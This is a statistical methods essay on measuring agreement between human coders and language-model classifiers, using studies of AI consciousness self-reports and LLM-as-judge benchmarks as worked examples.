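In 1971 Joseph Fleiss published a version of kappa for three or more coders, now called Fleiss' kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives the formula. Each answer's score is the share of coder pairs that agree on it. If three people code an answer as affirmation, affirmation and hedge, one of the three pairs agrees, so the answer scores 1/3. Observed agreement is the average score over all answers. Chance agreement is calculated by pooling all coders' labels, squaring each code's share of the pool and adding up the squares.

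Cohen's kappa lets each coder use a code at a different rate, while Fleiss' kappa pools the coders and assumes they share the same rates. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older two-coder coefficient, and not Cohen's kappa. In the worked example, Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa differ in the third decimal place. The gap grows when the classifier and the people use a code at very different rates.

Researchers should calculate the agreement coefficient for the human coders alone, then compare the classifier with each person. If they instead report a single Fleiss' kappa that includes the classifier as another coder, good human agreement could hide a poor classifier. With three people and a classifier, for example, half of the six pairs would contain only people.

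Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of labels for every answer, which rules out the common design in which a second coder reads only a subset. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have this restriction. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed part compares every pair of labels on the same answer, weighted so that an answer with four labels counts twice as much as one with two. Answers with a single label drop out because there is nothing to compare. The expected part is the disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the pool of all the remaining labels. For two coders and two codes, this reduces to

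alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the total number of labels, d is the number of answers on which the coders disagree, and n₀ and n₁ count how often each code appears in the pool. The worked example has 4,000 labels, of which 275 are affirmations (175 from the classifier and 100 from people), and 115 disagreements. Alpha is 1 − 3,999 × 115 / (3,725 × 275), or 0.55.

Krippendorff also works through a case with four coders and 12 items, where seven of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, so it drops out, and the other 40 labels give an alpha of 0.74. Alpha's ability to handle missing labels is one reason why Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose it as the standard for coded text. But if coders skipped the answers they found difficult, the remaining labels would come from easier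 answers, and alpha would be too high.

### Ordered codes

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, but confusing a denial with an affirmation is arguably worse than confusing a denial with a hedge. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, addressed this by giving partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement

With linear weights, a disagreement of one step counts as 1 and a disagreement of two steps as 2. Quadratic weights make them 1 and 4. To see the effect, split the worked example's "not an affirmation" into hedges and denials:

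| | People: affirm | People: hedge | People: deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: affirm** | 80 | 85 | 10 | 175 |
| **Classifier: hedge** | 18 | 157 | 50 | 225 |
| **Classifier: deny** | 2 | 48 | 1,550 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | 100 | 290 | 1,610 | 2,000 |

For the same classifier and the same answers, kappa for the three codes is 0.68 without weights, 0.75 with linear weights and 0.81 with quadratic weights. For affirmations against everything else, it is 0.55.

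Alpha has equivalent options for different types of codes. In Krippendorff's example with the missing labels, alpha is 0.74 if we treat the codes as unordered names, 0.815 if we treat them as ranks and 0.85 if we treat them as evenly spaced numbers.

Partial credit makes sense for a distress score from 0 to 10, where a 6 and a 7 mean nearly the same thing, but it is a poor choice for a study that counts affirmations. The classifier's most common serious error in the table is coding a hedge as an affirmation. This error nearly doubles the reported rate, yet weighted kappa gives it partial credit. Some codes, such as a refusal to answer, also have no place in an order from yes to no.

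### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet, a statistician, objects to the idea that coders might have been guessing throughout. In his model, a coder guesses only on the cases that leave him or her unsure, so agreement by chance can occur only where at least one coder has guessed. Nobody can observe which labels were guesses. Gwet therefore estimates their share from how evenly the coders use the two codes, on the grounds that people who guess will split their labels about half and half. If p is the average of the two coders' affirmation rates, the estimated share of guesses is 4p(1 − p). Guesses match half the time, so

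chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

In the worked example, p is 0.069 and chance agreement is 0.128, so AC1 = (0.9425 − 0.128) / (1 − 0.128) = 0.93. With more than two codes, chance agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over the codes, divided by one less than the number of codes.

| Coefficient | Meaning of "chance" | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Both coders label at random, each at their own rates | Two coders; ordered codes with weights |
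| Fleiss' kappa | All coders label at random, at shared rates | Three or more coders, same number of labels per answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels come from one shuffled pool | Any number of coders, missing labels, ordered codes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coders guess on some answers only, evenly between codes | Two or more coders; disputed for rare codes |

### The dispute over prevalence

If half of the 2,000 answers are affirmations, and the classifier's recall stays at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.95, it finds 800 of the 1,000 affirmations and wrongly flags 50 of the other 1,000 answers. Raw agreement falls from 0.94 to 0.875, but kappa rises from 0.55 to 0.75.

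| True prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Gwet considers it a defect that kappa falls when one category is rare. In his example, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree on 118 of them (94.4 percent), all rated positive. Most people would call these raters reliable, yet Scott's pi is −0.03 and kappa is about the same.

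Gwet supports this with a proof. If raters are as accurate on positive cases as on negative ones, and their errors are independent, raw agreement doesn't depend on prevalence, so a coefficient that collapses when prevalence changes must have a faulty chance term. He also simulated raters who guessed 5 percent of the time in a population with 95 percent positive cases. Kappa was 32 to 39 percent below the true reliability, as defined in his model, while AC1 was within 1 percent of it. AC1 became more widely used after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorder.

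The extreme case occurred by accident in Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judge models. The standard way of loading one benchmark put the better response first in every pair, so the reference label was always "first". Kappa was therefore exactly 0 for every judge, regardless of its accuracy. A classifier of self-reports would also get a kappa of 0 on a gold set with no affirmations.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa. They argue that high agreement should count for less when one code dominates, because it is easier to reach. If two raters each call 90 percent of cases positive, they must agree on at least 80 percent of all cases. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also point out that 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters with the same rates would disagree.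 This probability shrinks as a code becomes rare, which is why AC1 moves in the opposite direction from kappa. The "true" reliability in the simulation comes from the same model as AC1, so AC1 should be expected to be closer to it.

Their criticism applies to the worked example. The program that labels every answer "not an affirmation" has an AC1 of 0.95, higher than the real classifier's 0.93. In Gwet's own example, one rater found two negative cases and the other found five, with none in common. If those rare cases were the category of interest, such as affirmations of consciousness, the two coders would not have agreed on a single one.

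*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, an epidemiology paper, gives another reason to take a low kappa seriously. It links kappa, under certain conditions, to how much misclassification weakens an observed association. Suppose the running classifier is applied to two models, one that truly affirms consciousness in 1 percent of its answers and another that does so in 5 percent. The classifier would report 5.75 and 8.75 percent, so a fivefold difference would look like a 1.5-fold one. With true rates of 10 and 50 percent, it would report 12.5 and 42.5 percent, a 3.4-fold difference. The classifier's recall and specificity are the same in both cases, but it is much less useful for comparing models that rarely affirm.

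Gwet wants a coefficient that measures a property of the coders and stays the same when they move to another collection, whereas kappa measures how well the labels separate the answers in one particular collection. Kappa is the right measure for a study that counts rare affirmations, and AC1 should not be the headline figure. But Gwet is right that a low kappa does not prove careless coding. Similarly, a kappa of 0.55 in one study and 0.75 in another may come from equally accurate classifiers. Reporting recall and specificity next to kappa lets readers tell whether the classifiers differ in accuracy.

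The same problem can arise within a single study if researchers forget to apply the sampling weights. The stratified sample of 375 answers described earlier overrepresents affirmations by design. Counting every answer equally gives a raw agreement of 0.73 and a kappa of 0.43. Applying the weights gives 0.94 and 0.56, close to the figures for the whole collection.

### Why a correlation is not enough

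Studies that use rating scales often report a correlation instead of a coefficient of agreement. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a constant error doesn't affect it. Suppose people rate the distress in five responses as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the classifier rates them as 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, even though none of the scores match. If the study counts responses that score 5 or higher, the count is one using the human ratings and three using the classifier's.

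The survey study by Bedemariam and colleagues shows a smaller gap of this kind. The five models ranked the summaries in roughly the same order as people did but often gave them different ratings. On the study's three-point scale, the models' rank correlations with people ran from 0.50 to 0.63, and their kappas from 0.34 to 0.44. Llama 3.3 had the highest correlation, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest kappa.

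A handful of plainly distraught responses can also produce a high correlation between two judges who disagree about every response near the cut-off.

### Precision and recall for every code

The three-code kappa of 0.68 looks respectable, and raw agreement for the same table is 0.89. Neither figure gives much warning of what happens to affirmations and hedges:

| Code | Precision | Recall | Specific agreement |
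|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Hedge | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Deny | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Denials make up four fifths of the collection and dominate any pooled figure, and the classifier codes them well. However, it recognises only 157 of the 290 hedges, coding 85 of the others as affirmations and 48 as denials. Anyone comparing how often models hedge would need to know this, and an average over the codes would obscure it.

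The last column comes from *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, which recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. Each value is twice the number of answers on which both coders used the code, divided by the combined number of times the two coders used it. For affirmations, that is 2 × 80 / (175 + 100) = 0.58. This is identical to the F1 score, but it doesn't require treating one coder as the reference, so researchers can use it to compare two people or a person with a classifier.

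### Raw agreement and kappa in recent classifier studies

Norman and colleagues made the largest recent comparison of raw agreement and kappa. Their 21 judges chose the better of two responses in three benchmarks. Raw agreement with the reference labels was higher than kappa every time, by an average of 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Kappa can never exceed raw agreement, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction.

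The paper concludes that a judge with 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. It attributes the gap to chance, but its own numbers don't support that. MT-Bench allows three labels (first response, second response, tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third. Raw agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78. The two measures more likely differ because they cover different items. Raw agreement leaves out the pairs that the human experts called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably reflects how the judges handled ties. The paper also wrongly states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they lower it.

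JudgeBench is a better test of the chance correction because each of its 350 items has an objectively correct answer and no human ties. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the reference on 66.4 percent of items, but random guessing would agree on about 50 percent, so its kappa was only 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 95.6 percent and had a kappa of 0.875. Rankings by kappa also differed between benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's kappa on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how it will code self-reports.

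Switching from raw agreement to kappa can reverse a ranking of models on the same items. In the study by Bedemariam and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest kappa but tied for the lowest raw agreement with people, at 76 percent.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can also be very small. When Alnasser and colleagues checked their classifier's flags for explicit apologies, 97.2 percent raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.94. In the worked example, 94 percent raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.55, so no fixed correction can convert one measure into the other.

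### Confidence intervals

A coefficient estimated from a few hundred answers can be imprecise when the code is rare. With 400 randomly sampled answers, the worked example's kappa of 0.55 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.16, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.39 to 0.71. With 200 answers, the margin is about 0.23.

Norman and colleagues give no intervals, reasoning that they scored each benchmark in full and that it is not a sample. This is reasonable for describing agreement on those 350 JudgeBench items, but judging which judge is better in general requires allowing for a margin of roughly 0.04 around the best kappas, about the difference between the top two judges (0.875 and 0.841).

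Some formulas for these margins are misleading. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, corrected earlier formulas for two coders, which tended to overestimate the error. For Fleiss' kappa, the usual formula assumes that coders agree no more than chance would predict. Gwet, in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, warns that this formula is invalid for confidence intervals, although widely used software such as SPSS includes it. Even correct formulas are unreliable in small samples. In Gwet's simulations of 20 cases with 95 percent in one category, the standard deviation of kappa across samples was about 0.39, but the formula estimated it at about 0.18.

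The bootstrap is usually easier, and it works for any of the coefficients:

1. Draw answers at random from the gold set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. Keep all the labels of an answer together.
2. Recalculate the coefficient.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

For a stratified gold set, researchers resample separately within each group and apply the weights in every round. To compare two classifiers on the same answers, they should calculate the difference between the kappas in each round and report the interval for that difference, because the classifiers' separate intervals can overlap even when one classifier is reliably better.

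The procedure above treats the answers as independent, which self-reports often are not. Suppose the 400 answers are ten answers to each of 40 prompts. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effect on the variance:

inflation = 1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation of errors within a prompt

With a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 400 answers then carry about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the margin around kappa grows from 0.16 to about 0.38. The remedy is to draw whole prompts instead of single answers, including all ten answers each time a prompt is drawn. In studies with several turns, the unit should be the whole conversation. If every model received the same prompts, each draw of a prompt should include the answers from all the models.

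The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of prompts. With only five, there is too little variation to draw on, and the interval will usually be too narrow. Rare codes cause a similar problem. If a gold set contains only three affirmations, about one bootstrap sample in 20 will contain none, and recall will be undefined for those samples. Researchers then need more affirmations, because no method of calculation can make up for having so few.

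None of these intervals reflects the uncertainty that comes from the choice of coders. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, observes that the usual methods account for the sampling of cases but treat the raters as fixed. An interval computed from two coders therefore applies only to those two, and the agreement between a different pair might fall outside it.

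### What to put in the results table

Suppose two people independently code the same 400 random answers, and the classifier codes them too. The results for affirmations might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Coder 1 and coder 2 | Classifier and coder 1 | Classifier and coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say affirmation | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Only the first says affirmation | 4 | 19 | 18 |
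| Only the second says affirmation | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Neither says affirmation | 374 | 361 | 360 |
| Raw agreement | 97.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Kappa (95% interval) | 0.75 (0.60–0.90) | 0.55 (0.39–0.71) | 0.57 (0.41–0.72) |
| Affirmations found | 20 and 22 | 35 and 20 | 35 and 22 |

The human column is the yardstick. A kappa of 0.55 would look acceptable if the two people had reached only 0.50 with each other, and it looks worse beside their 0.75. All three columns must use the same answers, because people who agree at 0.75 on easy answers might not do so on the ones the classifier was tested on. (How large a shortfall is tolerable is a separate decision, for which kappa cut-offs and formal tests exist.)

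The four counts take little space and let a reader recalculate every two-code coefficient in this section, along with precision and recall against either person. A study with three codes should report the full three-by-three table, and a stratified study should report both the raw and the weighted counts.

The counts also show the direction of the errors, which none of the coefficients does. The classifier and coder 1 disagree on 23 answers, and the classifier labeled 19 of them affirmations. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 400 samples. A classifier with 19 misses and four false alarms would have the same raw agreement and nearly the same kappa, but it would find too few affirmations instead of too many. The two human coders disagree with each other on ten answers, four in one direction and six in the other, so their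 affirmation rates are nearly the same, at 5 and 5.5 percent, compared with 8.75 percent for the classifier.

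## Testing whether errors gather in hedged and unusual answers

A classifier can agree well with human coders over a whole gold set and still misread most answers of one kind. This does limited harm if every model and prompt in the study produces such answers equally often. But if one model hedges far more than the others, or one prompt elicits fragments and verse, the errors will be concentrated in the results for that model or prompt and can be mistaken for a real difference.

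### Claude 4 Opus and the self-referential prompt

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tested whether models report experiences more often after attending to their own processing. They told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and to avoid abstract, third-person explanations. After each model responded, they asked it "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" Three control conditions ended with the same question. In one, the model first wrote about Roman history. In another, it first generated ideas about consciousness. In the zero-shot condition, it received only the question. Fifty trials per model and condition produced 1,400 answers.

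The classifier saw the final question and answer but not the earlier conversation. It returned 1 if the answer reported a subjective experience and 0 if it denied or failed to report one. Under the prompt's rules, answers that only discussed the question intellectually got a 0, but "a minimal direct description of an experiential state" was enough for a 1. The prompt had no code for hedged answers. As validation, Berg and colleagues mention "stable results across runs" and little variation on benchmark examples, but they report no comparison with human codes.

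| Share of answers coded as reporting experience | Zero-shot | Ideas about consciousness | History | Self-referential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The classifier counted Claude 4 Opus as reporting an experience in all 50 zero-shot trials. The appendix prints two excerpts from that condition: "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience" and "I cannot verify or deny the presence of qualia". Most people would call both hedges.

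The classifier may have counted hedges as reports. An answer about processing, uncertainty and the limits of introspection can sound like a minimal description of a state, and the prompt did not mention answers that amount to "I can't tell". This would explain the 100 percent, but not why the classifier scored 78 percent of the answers in the condition about consciousness as 0, since the printed excerpts there hedge in much the same way ("I don't know if there is subjective experience").

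The excerpts could also be misleading because they are only a sentence or two long, and the rest of those answers may have described something like attention or curiosity. A clerical mistake is also possible, such as printing excerpts from a different run.

Berg and colleagues accept the 100 percent figure. They suggest that talk of consciousness triggers a trained disclaimer in Opus ("I cannot know whether I am conscious"), and that prompts which avoid the topic don't trigger it. This fits the low figure in the condition about consciousness, but it fits the printed zero-shot excerpts poorly, because they contain the kind of disclaimer that the zero-shot prompt supposedly avoids. In the main text, they also use a similar Opus answer ("Maybe nothing, maybe something faint or alien") as an example of a denial.

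Two people could settle most of this by coding the 200 Opus answers as affirmation, hedge or denial without knowing the condition. If they coded nearly all the zero-shot answers as hedges, the classifier would be wrong. If they coded most as affirmations, the excerpts would be unrepresentative and the authors' explanation would be more plausible. The result also matters for the study's hypothesis, because the self-referential prompt currently appears to make no difference to Opus, whose rate is 100 percent with and without it. If the zero-shot answers are really hedges, the classifier's errors have hidden an effect that may be as large as in the other models.

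The other models' control answers are mostly stock denials, which any classifier should get right. In 17 of the 21 combinations of model and control condition, the classifier counted no answers as reports. Those 850 answers would dominate a random gold set and make agreement look reassuringly high. The hard cases are in the self-referential condition, partly because its prompt discourages ordinary explanatory prose. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "This." and "Focus." in some trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced lines such as "The loop is the being." A coder could read "Focus." as a one-word description of an experience or as the model continuing its assigned task. The classifier counted 33 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 50 answers as reports, but the paper does not show how it classified the fragments.

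Human coders would probably also find a large difference between conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's statement "I'm conscious of my own consciousness" is a claim of experience by any standard. The exact rates of 66, 96 and 100 percent are less certain.

Nobody seems to have published human codes for these answers, but the classifier's labels have been reported as facts about the model. Berg and colleagues repeat the same table on their project page, with a footnote about Opus's "high baseline claims", and The Decoder's *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced* reported that Opus "sometimes still made experience claims in the control runs".

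In the closest thing to a replication, Kaiser and Enderby did not use the classifier. They gave three open-weight models a similar self-referential prompt, then asked yes-or-no questions and recorded the probability of "Yes". For questions about the model's own sentience, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in Qwen, from 0.22 to 0.45 in Llama and from 0.09 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS. A few questions accounted for most of the rise, including whether the model can attend to its own mental states. For questions about human sentience, the average fell from 0.96 to 0.68 in Qwen and to 0.62 in Llama, so some of the effect may be general confusion. The direction agrees with Berg and colleagues, but the increases are far smaller than a jump from 0 to 100 percent. The models and questions also differ, so the gap does not show that the original classifier was wrong.

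### DenialBench and the half-point hedge

DenialBench, which Skylar DeTure presents in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, does have a label for hedges, but it's unclear how the classifier used it. The benchmark covers 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 per model. Each model first says which creative-writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, then writes a response to that prompt, and finally reflects on the experience and rates it on 16 scales. A language model labelled the first and third turns for denial and for uncertainty. Each conversation then receives points:

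denial points = 1 for each turn labelled a denial + 0.5 for each turn labelled a hedge but not a denial

A model's denial rate is its average number of points divided by two. DeTure says that people validated the labels on "a random subsample" but doesn't give the subsample's size or the level of agreement.

The paper's limitations section contradicts this scheme. DeTure writes there that the labels collapse a spectrum into two categories, so a model that calls the question "genuinely uncertain" gets the same label as one that flatly denies having preferences. The two passages could be consistent if an answer can carry both the label for hedging and the label for denial. The formula allows this, since it awards the half point only when there is no denial label. If the classifier routinely gave hedged answers both labels, they would count as full denials despite the half-point rule.

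The weight given to hedges matters little across the whole benchmark. DeTure counts 523 denials and 65 hedges in the first turn, and 825 denials and 284 hedges in the reflection. If none of those hedges also carries a denial label, the overall denial rate is 16.6 percent when each hedge counts as half a denial. It would be 14.7 percent if hedges counted as zero and 18.5 percent if they counted as full denials.

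How the classifier labels hedges can greatly change a single model's result. A model that hedged in every turn would have a denial rate of 50 percent under the formula, but 100 percent if the classifier labelled its hedges as denials. DeTure reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never denied having preferences in the first turn but denied experience in half of its reflections, and classes it among the models that engage at first and then recant. A person could read those reflections, roughly 20 answers, in under an hour to check whether they were denials or hedges.

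A random subsample would not show whether errors gather in hedged and unusual answers. In 200 random conversations, we would expect about three hedges in the first turns and 12 in the reflections, spread over 115 models. The classifier could misclassify all the first-turn hedges and still match the human codes on more than 98 percent of first turns.

### Mark the features before looking at the verdicts

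To test whether errors gather in hedged answers, researchers need a definition of "hedged" that doesn't depend on the classifier. In the worked example, the classifier coded 133 of the 290 hedges as something else, and anyone who examined only the answers it coded as hedges would miss all 133.

Grouping answers by the human codes doesn't solve the problem either, because an answer that people coded as a hedge is by definition not an affirmation, so recall for affirmations is undefined in that group. It's better to mark features of the text that can occur in an answer with any code. For example, "I do feel something, though I can't prove it" contains a statement of uncertainty even if every coder calls it an affirmation.

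| Feature | Mark it when the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | states a limit on what the model can know or say | "whether it feels like anything remains unclear" |
| Fragment | contains no complete clause | "This." |
| Verse or chant | repeats or circles without a plain statement | "The being is this." |
| Role-play | speaks as a character, or follows an instruction to do so | "As the ship's computer, I dread the silence" |
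| Quotation | reports someone else's claim | "Some users tell me I'm conscious" |
| Undercut claim | casts doubt on its own reliability | "that is what I am trained to say" |

The role-play and quotation examples are invented. The others come from Berg and colleagues, and the last is especially hard to code. When the researchers strengthened internal features of Llama that they associate with deception, one of its answers was a denial of being conscious, followed by a sentence attributing that denial to its training. A coder who follows the instruction to code the claim as written will call this a denial, but another may read the second sentence as a retraction.

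One or two people can mark these features in the gold set without seeing the classifier's codes, preferably before anyone assigns the human codes. A script can mark simpler features, such as a length of fewer than five words, in the whole collection. The keyword list in *Who Put the I in AI?* is a poor classifier but would do reasonably well at detecting hedging phrases.

The next step is to repeat the table of counts for each subgroup. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 answers in the worked example contain a statement of uncertainty:

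| | With uncertainty | Without uncertainty | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Human-coded affirmations | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Misses | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| False alarms | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Recall | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| True rate | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Reported rate | 25.75% | 4.5% | 8.75% |

Answers that state uncertainty make up a fifth of the total but contain 97 of the 115 errors. About four in five of the classifier's affirmative labels on these answers are wrong, while it performs very well on the rest. The overall specificity of 0.95 is therefore not a good estimate for either group.

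Researchers should choose the subgroups before they look at the errors. With 20 subgroups, one will probably look unusually bad by chance. The table also needs a row for answers to which the classifier gave no usable code, because these may gather in one group too. In Kumar's (2026) study of disaster reports, *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, the judge model Qwen 3.8 Flash checked whether reports stated their date and other publication details. It returned no usable verdict for 28 of 56 professional reports, but for only three of 102 machine-written ones.

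### When error rates differ between conditions

Classifier error is differential when its rate differs between the things being compared. Suppose a researcher asks a model about consciousness under two prompts, and the model actually affirms consciousness in 5 percent of its answers under each. Prompt A produces plain answers, while prompt B produces musing ones that the classifier often mistakes for affirmations.

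| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Affirmations correctly flagged, as a share of all answers | 4% | 4% |
| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 4.75% | 28.5% |
| Rate the classifier reports | 8.75% | 32.5% |

The researcher would report that prompt B nearly quadruples claims of consciousness, although it has no effect on them. Collecting more answers would make this worse by narrowing the confidence interval around a difference that doesn't exist. A gold set that pools answers from both prompts wouldn't expose the problem either. With equal numbers from each prompt, it would give a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of about 0.83, and using those figures to correct the rate for each prompt (a later section covers correction) would still leave a large gap between the prompts.

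Specificity can fall under prompt B even if the classifier's error rates for each type of answer are the same as under prompt A. In the subgroup table, specificity is 0.78 for answers with a statement of uncertainty and 0.99 for the others. About a fifth of the non-affirmations in the table contain such a statement. If a prompt raised this share to 100 percent, overall specificity would fall to 0.78 and, at the same recall, the reported rate would rise from 8.75 to 25 percent. Any prompt or training method that makes models more tentative can therefore appear to make them claim experience more often.

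A simple calculation gives the amount of differential error that would explain a result away. If the true rates are equal and recall is the same in both conditions, then

required difference in specificity = reported gap / (1 − true rate)

For the two prompts, this is 0.2375 / 0.95 = 0.25. For most of the models Berg and colleagues tested, the reported gap is 100 points, so specificity would have to fall from 1 to 0. That is hard to believe because many of the printed answers are plain claims of experience.

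DenialBench has a smaller gap. Among conversations where the model had not denied having preferences, 9.8 percent of reflections were labeled as containing a denial if the model had chosen a consciousness-themed writing prompt, compared with 16.2 percent if it had chosen another theme. DeTure calls such prompts "protective" but leaves the causal direction open. If the classifier's specificity were about seven points higher for the consciousness-themed group, this gap would appear even if both groups had the same rate of real denials. That seems possible, since a model that has just written about consciousness may use more experiential language in its reflection, which could make a hedge look less like a denial.

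Ruling out a difference of that size takes many human codes. With 50 human-coded non-affirmations per condition, a difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.14, so it would be hard to miss. Researchers would need about 430 per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.95 to 0.90. Yet that small fall raises the reported rate from 8.75 to 13.5 percent, a false effect nearly as large as the true rate. Finding no significant difference in accuracy is weak evidence when the gold set is small, so papers should report the confidence interval for the difference in specificity and compare it with the difference that would explain the result.

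### Regression and thin cells

Subgroup tables handle one or two features well. When hedging, fragments, answer length, model and prompt all overlap, a regression can help to separate them. Researchers should fit one model to the human-coded non-affirmations, with false alarms as the outcome, and another to the human-coded affirmations, with misses as the outcome. A single model of "errors" would mix mistakes that push the reported rate in opposite directions. For false alarms, a logistic regression might take the form

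log-odds of a false alarm = a + b × uncertainty + c × fragment + d × prompt B

The coefficient b measures how much a statement of uncertainty raises the odds of a false alarm when the other features stay the same. In the subgroup table, the odds are 80 to 280 with such a statement and 15 to 1,525 without one, a 29-fold difference. The coefficient d is the most important one for comparing prompts. If it is close to zero once the text features are in the model, the classifier probably treats similar answers alike, and prompt B produces more of the difficult ones. If d stays large, something about prompt B's answers that the checklist has not captured is causing errors, and someone should read the misclassified answers to identify it. The reported rates are biased in both cases.

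A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per coefficient. The full example has 95 false alarms, which is enough for several features. A random gold set of 400 answers would have about 19 false alarms and four misses, enough to test one or two features for false alarms and none for misses. The uncertainty calculation also has to account for repeated answers to the same prompt, as the bootstrap by prompt does.

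A random sample may contain very few answers of an unusual form. If 20 of the 2,000 answers are fragments, a sample of 400 will include about four of them, so coders should read all 20. A random sample may also contain too few answers from small combinations of model and condition. Berg and colleagues have 28 combinations, so 15 answers from each would make a gold set of 420. It would make sense to take fewer from the combinations full of stock denials and more from Opus and the self-referential condition, then use sampling weights to restore the true proportions in any overall figure.

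The sample should also include several answers to each self-referential question, because one answer per question would miss much of the variety. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) measured how much the claims in a model's answers varied when researchers repeated the same question. Reports of subjective experience after a self-referential prompt varied more than answers to unresolvable philosophical questions or to questions with a checkable answer, with no overlap between the three groups.

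### How much agreement changes with the type of text

Evidence from outside self-report research suggests that agreement between language models and human coders often differs greatly between types of text. Kumar compared situation reports by humanitarian organisations with reports that language models had written from social-media posts. Judge models decided whether each report contained each of 15 kinds of information. Kumar coded 100 of these decisions, half from each type of report, without seeing the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa with Kumar was 0.76 on the organisations' reports and 0.47 on the model-written ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's kappa fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73.

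With about 50 items of each type, the margin of error on Luna's fall is probably as large as the fall itself. The fall would still worry anyone using Luna, because the study compares these two types of report. On one disaster, Gemini scored the best set of machine-written reports slightly above the professional ones for completeness (0.827 to 0.821, a difference far from significant), while Luna scored the professional ones higher (0.845 to 0.819).

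*KoAGE* (2026), a test of whether models understand new Korean words, found a similar difference. The kappa between a judge and a human expert was 0.85 for answers that models gave after seeing only the word, and 0.57 for definitions that models wrote when they also had information about its use. The study also shows why good results on benchmark examples are weak evidence of accuracy on real answers. The candidate judges were right 96 to 97 percent of the time on pairs of words and definitions with known answers, but the chosen judge agreed with the expert 89 percent of the time on real model answers, using an equally simple two-way code.

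Agreement can vary just as much between codes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) had three judges assess replies to users showing signs of psychosis on seven criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. The judges' overall kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

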